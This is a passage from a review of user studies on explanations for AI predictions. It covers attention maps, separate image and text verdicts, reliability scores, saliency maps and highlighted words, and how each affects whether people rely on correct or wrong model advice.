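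On average, participants ranked text first, the combined display second, no explanation third and maps last. They estimated the version with maps to be 17% less accurate than the version with text, although both gave equally accurate advice. Participants took about 43 seconds per case with text or the combined display, just under 40 with a map and 36 without an explanation.

### Separate verdicts on photographs and specifications

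A model that uses several kinds of input could also show the user the prediction it would make from each kind alone. If the photographs and the written data lead to different predictions, the user has a reason to look more closely. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a preregistered experiment with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars.

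Participants saw photographs of a car, its specifications and the asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had independently established the correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 provided the advice as separate image-based and attribute-based verdicts, not attention maps. For example, the image-based verdict might be that the price was reasonable given the photographs, and the attribute-based verdict that it was too high given the mileage and age.

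Each of four groups of 60 people saw a different display:

| Display | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 43.8% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 36.4% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with written explanation | 71.9% | 40.0% | 63.9% |
| All three verdicts with written explanations | 77.4% | 35.4% | 66.9% |

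Averaged over the groups with and without written explanations, the separate verdicts raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Both changes were statistically significant. Together, they raised the share of correct decisions by 2.2 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.074 in a one-sided test). The experiment had too few participants to reliably detect a gain smaller than 3.7 points.

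Written explanations did somewhat better. They raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The rate at which people overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could easily be due to chance. But Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations affected people differently depending on whether the advice was right. The increase in correct decisions was significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025), but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold.

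The researchers had expected the separate verdicts to help most when they disagreed, because people would then be warned of a possible problem. Instead, the effect appeared only when they agreed:

| Photograph and specification verdicts | Separate verdicts shown? | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
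| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People evidently took agreement as confirmation. This was a mistake in the experiment, because the team had selected listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants didn't know this and received no feedback that could have shown them. Outside the experiment, agreement may well be a sign that the advice is correct, so their assumption was not unreasonable. However, all the verdicts came from the same model, so they could share an error.

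It is less clear why disagreement had no effect. Participants weren't told how to interpret it, and they never learned why one source had outweighed the other. The written explanation for each separate verdict covered only the photographs or only the specifications, and the researchers had instructed the model not to mention any conflict when explaining the overall verdict. Participants may also have already noticed something odd about these cars. Even when the separate verdicts were hidden, people overrode wrong advice somewhat more often if the verdicts disagreed, but this difference is based on only eight listings of each kind.

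The separate verdicts are also a weaker guide to the overall verdict than the display suggests. The team ran GPT-5.1 three times for each car, once with the photographs and price, once with the specifications and price, and once with everything. The third run did not use the results of the first two. If a car had high mileage but was in unusually good condition, the overall verdict could depend on the combination, which neither separate verdict would reflect. Agarwal's objection to separate maps for images and text also applies here.

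Attention maps don't contain verdicts, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. But people might similarly treat a map that highlights the expected object as confirmation of the answer, and attention often falls on the relevant region even when the answer is wrong.

### When following more often helps

The used-car experiment shows that a display can improve people's decisions without making them much better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. People who saw only the overall verdict followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and wrong advice 56.2% of the time, a gap of 11.6 points. People who saw all three verdicts and their explanations followed both kinds of advice more often, at 77.4% and 64.6%, but the gap was nearly the same, at 12.8 points.

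Whether this is an improvement depends on the model. In a decision with only two options, overriding wrong advice always produces the right answer, so the share of correct decisions is

accuracy = pf + (1 − p)r

where p is the share of advice that is correct, f is the rate at which people follow correct advice, and r is the rate at which they override wrong advice. Take 100 cars and a model that is right about 75 of them. With the plainest display, people make 75 × 0.678 = 50.85 correct decisions by following the model and 25 × 0.438 = 10.95 by overriding it, or 61.8 in total. With the richest display, they make 58.05 and 8.85, or 66.9 in total.

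If the model were right about only 25 of the 100 cars and people behaved as before, the plainest display would lead to 25 × 0.678 + 75 × 0.438 = 49.8 correct decisions, and the richest to 25 × 0.774 + 75 × 0.354 = 45.9. The richest display, which was 5 points better in the earlier case, would be about 4 points worse in this one.

| Share of advice that is correct | Plainest display | Richest display |
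|---|---|---|
| 75% | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The richest display raised f by 9.6 points and lowered r by 8.4, so it gives a net gain if 9.6p is greater than 8.4(1 − p), which is true when the model is right more than about 47% of the time. These changes include the effect of the written explanations. The separate verdicts alone raised f by 4.9 points and lowered r by 6.1, so they give a net gain only if the model is right more than about 55% of the time.

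These calculations assume that people would keep the same habits with a much worse model, but repeated absurd advice would probably make them suspicious. Without feedback, though, they could take a long time to notice the errors. A model that is accurate on average can also be wrong most of the time for some kinds of input, as LXMERT is on questions about blue objects. A display that encourages people to agree with the model would do harm on those questions.

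With the 75% model, participants would have done better still by accepting every verdict. They would then have been right 75% of the time, compared with 66.9% in the best group. People improve on the model's accuracy only if they override its mistakes without rejecting too much of its correct advice, and neither the verdicts nor the explanations made them clearly better at this.

### Signals of reliability

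By contrast, the quality scores that He and colleagues displayed beside written explanations helped people judge both correct and incorrect answers to multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points. People accepted incorrect answers less often, by 15.4 points, and rejected correct ones less often, by 5.3 points.

Both f and r went up, as appropriate reliance requires, so the scores would have helped whatever share of the answers was correct. This is the main difference from the used-car experiment, where the separate verdicts showed people how parts of the input looked to the model. The scores gave people some indication of whether to believe a particular answer, because they tended to be higher when the model was right. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in the user study, the average score was 0.32 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

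The attention maps in the 2021 error-map study looked almost equally relevant for right and wrong answers, so they gave people no comparable sign of whether an answer was correct. In the used-car experiment, the team deliberately made agreement between verdicts useless as a sign of correctness, but people relied on it anyway. This suggests that developers should check how well a cue predicts correctness before they show it to users, because users may not be able to tell.

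A score is well calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. He and colleagues found that differences in calibration accounted for about 60% of the variation in people's accuracy. But they compared only four kinds of score, and a relationship that strong could easily arise by chance among four points. The poor results with random scores are better evidence that calibration matters.

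Participants couldn't see the image, so the gain may be smaller for people who can. Also, some of the gain could come from leaving out the "unsure" answers, if the scores changed which cases people were unsure about.

The scores also depended on a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check the visual details in LLaVA's explanations. On questions asked by blind and low-vision people, the share of details that passed this check was 0.24 higher for LLaVA's right answers than for its wrong ones. When GPT-4o checked its own explanations, the difference was only 0.02. This kind of check may therefore be of little use for the most capable model available, because no better model exists to do the checking. The combined score worked better on the multiple-choice questions, where the difference between GPT-4o's right and wrong answers was 0.27.

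### Heatmaps and probabilities on visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared a heatmap with a signal of reliability. The experiment gave 100 university students difficult visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. One group of 20 worked alone. The other four groups saw a model's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the model's probability for each option. The researchers chose puzzles so that each of these four groups saw six correct and four wrong answers.

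DCNet, an image-only network trained for these puzzles, produced the heatmaps and probabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a multimodal language model, wrote the explanations. The heatmaps marked the areas where covering a small square changed DCNet's score most, in either direction. The study therefore tests how people use heatmaps on a visual task, but it provides no specific evidence about maps of how a model combines images and text.

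Students working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw the model's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among the four kinds of support. With only 20 people per group, a modest benefit from heatmaps could have gone undetected, but it was evidently much smaller than the benefit of seeing the answer.

People who saw probabilities did best on average. They followed 75.8% of the model's correct answers and solved 37.5% of the puzzles it got wrong. People who saw written explanations followed 84.2% and solved 16.2%. This looks like the trade-off in the used-car experiment, with text leading people to accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Correcting the model was also much harder here, because a person who rejected its wrong answer still had to find the right one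 among the seven remaining options.

In a separate experiment, 27 students gave an answer, then saw the model's answer, and finally saw either a heatmap or a written explanation. They could change their own answer at each step. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the model's answer, but did not improve further after the explanation, when it was 48.8%. Their average confidence on a five-point scale fell slightly from 3.66 to 3.61 after they saw the model's answer, then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The published averages combine heatmaps and written explanations, so they don't show how much each contributed to the increase in confidence.

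The probabilities contained more useful information than the students used. Cohen and colleagues tested a simple rule on the probability group's answers, which accepted DCNet's answer if its most likely option was far enough ahead of the second and otherwise kept the student's. This would have solved 69.5% of the puzzles, while the students solved 60.5%. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment and applied it to the same data, so it might do worse on new puzzles. It would also fail whenever DCNet put a wrong option far ahead, and people would then need evidence from the puzzle itself to catch the mistake.

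## Reviews and experiments with images or text alone

Researchers have run many more user studies on image classifiers and text models than on vision-language models. People probably read a highlighted patch of a photograph much the same way whether or not the model also received a question, so these studies can help show when highlighting is useful. But their displays didn't link words to image regions, so they can't show whether people understand such links.

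### A review of 68 user studies

In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, Müller (2024) reviewed experiments on whether saliency maps help people perform a task. She searched the literature in February 2024 and included studies that used real neural networks, real attribution methods and images of physical objects. Each study also had to compare the maps with something else and measure performance, such as accuracy or speed. She left out ratings of trust and measures of people's mental models, so the review provides little evidence on whether people can describe what a model has learned.

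The search produced 68 studies from 52 publications. More than half used Grad-CAM, and at least 62% tested laypeople. Besides image classifiers, the review covers VQA in at least six publications, including the main prediction experiments and the secret-image game. Its conclusions about VQA therefore come partly from those experiments and don't independently confirm their results.

Müller set no quality threshold beyond requiring understandable methods and interpretable results, so she accepted small samples and studies without statistical tests. Only 36 of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis. Of the 47 that compared showing people maps with showing them no explanation, 26 found at least one benefit, 33 found at least one null result and 14 found at least one negative effect. A study could fall into all three groups, and a benefit in a single condition counted as much as a consistent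 one. Müller warns against reading much into these totals.

She divides the studies mainly by whether the task is about the AI, such as predicting its output or finding a bias, or about the image, such as identifying a bird. Thirty-seven studies were of the first kind, 27 of the second and 4 of both.

| What people had to do | Usual effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Say which parts of the image affected the prediction | Helped |
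| Detect a bias or bug in the model | Helped, with the most consistent evidence |
| Learn how the model correctly tells similar classes apart | Helped |
| Understand why the model confuses similar classes | Did not help |
| Classify an image, whether easy or difficult | Rarely helped, except in comparison with chance |
| Learn to classify images, with maps as feedback | Helped |

In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, but in tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right. Müller attributes this to maps revealing errors in the first case and pointing to useful evidence in the second. But maps could also produce this pattern by making people generally more likely to doubt or accept the AI's answers, as in the error-map and used-car experiments. In one study in the review, maps helped doctors diagnose an eye disease when it was present, but also led them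 to see it in healthy eyes.

The choice of attribution method and the quality of the maps mattered less than Müller expected. In one experiment, people estimated the age of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. She thinks this is because they already knew where to look, but found it hard to translate wrinkles into an age. She concludes that maps help when a task depends on knowing which parts of an image the model used, but do little when people also need to know what the model detected there.

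This idea is plausible, but the review can't really test it. Müller had to infer what each task required from its description, and she drew her list of influential factors from the studies' results. A reviewer with enough freedom in describing the tasks can attribute almost any failure to a poor match between map and task. A better test would choose the tasks in advance and keep the procedure the same.

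### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did something close to this. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed about 240 for each of three tasks. Each task had three rounds, in which people studied five images along with a classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images. While studying, different groups of about 30 saw one of six kinds of attribution map, no map, or a control map that marked whatever stood out in the photograph, regardless of the classifier. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map couldn't give away the answer.

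The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves, but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, half of the predictions were wrong, so knowing the animals was not enough to predict the output. These are the averages over the three tests for some of the groups, where guessing would give 50%:

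| What people saw in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control map | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient map | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM raised accuracy by 21 points for huskies and wolves, a large effect for 15 training images. The best maps added about 10 points for the leaves. None of the six methods significantly improved accuracy for the foxes.

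Colin and colleagues offer the same explanation that Müller later adopted. If a map shows that the classifier relies on the snow, people know nearly the whole rule, but if it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know which ear shape indicates a kit fox. The team estimated how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more similar.

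That comparison covers only three pairs of classes, which also differed in other ways. The fox classifier may not have followed any rule simple enough for people to learn from 15 examples. If so, a display that showed *what* it found might have failed too. The team also found that scores on a deletion test didn't predict which maps would help people. Some of the methods that the test rated most faithful were among the least useful.

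The husky result is encouraging because people learned something about the model that they could apply without the maps. The 2018 VQA experiment, which also removed the maps after training, found no such benefit. One likely reason is that the husky classifier had one strong shortcut and two possible answers, while the VQA model had many tendencies and 1,000 possible answers. Ana's umbrella model also has a single shortcut, but a highlight on the red wall doesn't fully reveal it.

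### Judging whether a prediction is right

Maps were much less useful for recognising errors in *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021). The team ran 19 studies with 50 people each, using photographs of birds and everyday objects. They tested heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of an image. They also tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, classifiers that compare parts of an image with typical patches from their training images.

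In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. The class names were hidden.

| Explanation and images | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Grad-CAM, objects | 70.8% | 55.2% |
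| BagNet, objects | 66.0% | 64.4% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every row. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe a model even when it is wrong. The table shows that people often couldn't recognise errors, but it can't show that the explanations caused their belief, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. The team left out such a group because the class names were hidden, so its members would have had no information to base a judgement on. But they might still have said "right" most of the time because they expected a computer to be right.

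In the second task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird images, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, which is close to chance. When asked instead which class the classifier had chosen, they answered correctly 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. So even when the classifier was wrong, people could often tell which map belonged to its answer. That map may have looked more focused than the others, which would let people identify the classifier's answer without understanding the reason for it. The same may have happened with the MultiViz display.

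The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are harder to interpret, because the team simplified both displays so that laypeople could follow them. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the activation values and groups the patches by class, which isn't how many of these classifiers work. It also criticises using fine-grained ratings for vague concepts. These objections don't affect the two heatmap methods much.

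People valued the explanations anyway. They said that a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for a low-risk use, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. Their ratings of how well they understood the method fell slightly after they saw their own scores.

### Highlighted words and confidence

A map may also be less useful when people already have a simpler signal. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, compared highlighted words with the model's stated confidence. They had noticed that in earlier studies where explanations improved people's decisions, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one study, people working alone recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that makes people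 follow a more accurate AI more often will look helpful, as in the used-car experiment.

Bansal and colleagues therefore used a model about as accurate as their participants. People read 50 reviews of beers or books and decided whether each was positive or negative. Some worked alone, some saw the model's prediction and confidence, and others also saw LIME highlights on the words that contributed most to the prediction. Each condition had about 100 people, and everyone found out after each review whether they had been right.

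On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82% and the model scored 84%. People who saw the model's prediction and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights scored 88%. If both groups had 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the highlights would run from about −2.5 to +0.5 points. Unlike many null results from smaller studies, this one makes a useful benefit unlikely, at least for these 50 reviews. Highlights made no significant difference on the book reviews either. A third task used logic questions from a law-school admission test, with written explanations instead of highlights.

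Poor highlights don't seem to be the reason, because accuracy was not significantly better when one of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases by hand than with the automatic highlights. But 70% of the people who saw the hand-picked phrases for beer reviews said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the prediction and confidence.

The paper reports that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether or not it was correct. On the beer reviews, highlighting words for the predicted answer raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. But on the book reviews, the same kind of highlighting raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. The model made only eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, so a few unusual texts could account for either result.

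Seven of those eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which the model was least confident. People could therefore already tell from the confidence score where most of the errors were, so highlights could add little. The team also tried a display that highlighted words for both answers when confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the uncertain predictions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

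### Steering a bird classifier

People might learn more from a map if they could change it and see what happened. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a classifier that identifies birds by comparing patches of a photograph with patches of similar training images. In the interactive version, people chose which cells of a 7-by-7 grid the classifier should use, and it made a new prediction from those cells. For example, it misidentified a cardinal as a summer tanager when it used only the bird's body, but identified it correctly when the user added the beak.

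Eighteen people with a background in machine learning made 1,400 decisions about whether the classifier's original prediction was right. Half of the predictions were right.

| Display | All decisions | Prediction was right | Prediction was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed explanation | 72.68% | 85.21% | 60.13% |
| Interactive explanation | 73.57% | 86.79% | 59.39% |

The difference of 0.89 points was not statistically significant. People made decisions in batches of 20. If every batch were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −5 to +6 points, and it should be wider because the same people completed several batches. The study therefore doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either of the two displays helped.

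People treated a prediction as more reliable when it stayed the same after their changes. They rejected a wrong original prediction 52.55% of the time when the model repeated it, and 65.43% of the time when the model switched to the correct bird. People in the used-car experiment similarly took agreement between two verdicts as confirmation.

With the birds, this was a reasonable strategy. If the published averages can be combined, they imply that about three-quarters of right predictions stayed the same after people's changes, compared with 28% to 47% of wrong ones. But someone who accepted every prediction that stayed the same and rejected every one that changed would have been right only 64% to 73% of the time. Steering gave people information about the classifier, but probably not enough to improve on what they could already see.

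Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the photographs left little room for improvement because the birds were clearly visible and mostly centred. Complex scenes might be a better test, although redrawing a VQA model's attention on such scenes had mixed results in Alipour and colleagues' study.

### From highlights to links

Showing only *where* a model found its evidence has limits in VQA too. The highlight on the dump truck didn't show why the model identified it as a pickup. Examples of what activates a feature can supply some of that information. In all six publications in Müller's review that combined maps with information about concepts, the combination worked better than ordinary maps. Researchers who propose a new display often design their comparison to favour it, so these results may overstate the advantage, but they agree with the MultiViz naming study, where examples helped more than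 highlights.

The success with huskies may be harder to repeat with models that take two kinds of input. The husky classifier's only input is the photograph, so if it doesn't rely on the dog, it must rely on something else in the picture. A VQA model can also answer from the question alone, which a viewer used to reading maps from image classifiers may not expect.

Many questions also depend on how things are related, such as which animal is in which basket. Müller describes an experiment in which people could easily classify scenes from the highlighted parts when a single object defined the scene, but found it harder when the class depended on relations between objects or on the scene as a whole. Lines between words and regions might help here by showing which object goes with which part of the question.

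Text models offer the closest equivalent to such lines. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes highlights on single words from explanations that link pairs of words or longer phrases. In one example, a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney against a piece of evidence. A link between the name in the claim and the name in the evidence can show that the model matched the two, which highlighting the name doesn't show. The user study in Sun's thesis examines how evidence and written explanations help people check a model's verdicts, not whether people can use these links.

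Colin and colleagues' procedure would suit such a test. Researchers could train a VQA model to use a shortcut that depends on both the question and the image, such as naming the dominant colour only when asked about an umbrella. People would study the model's answers with separate highlights, with highlights and links, or with neither. They would then predict its answers to new questions without seeing any highlights or links.
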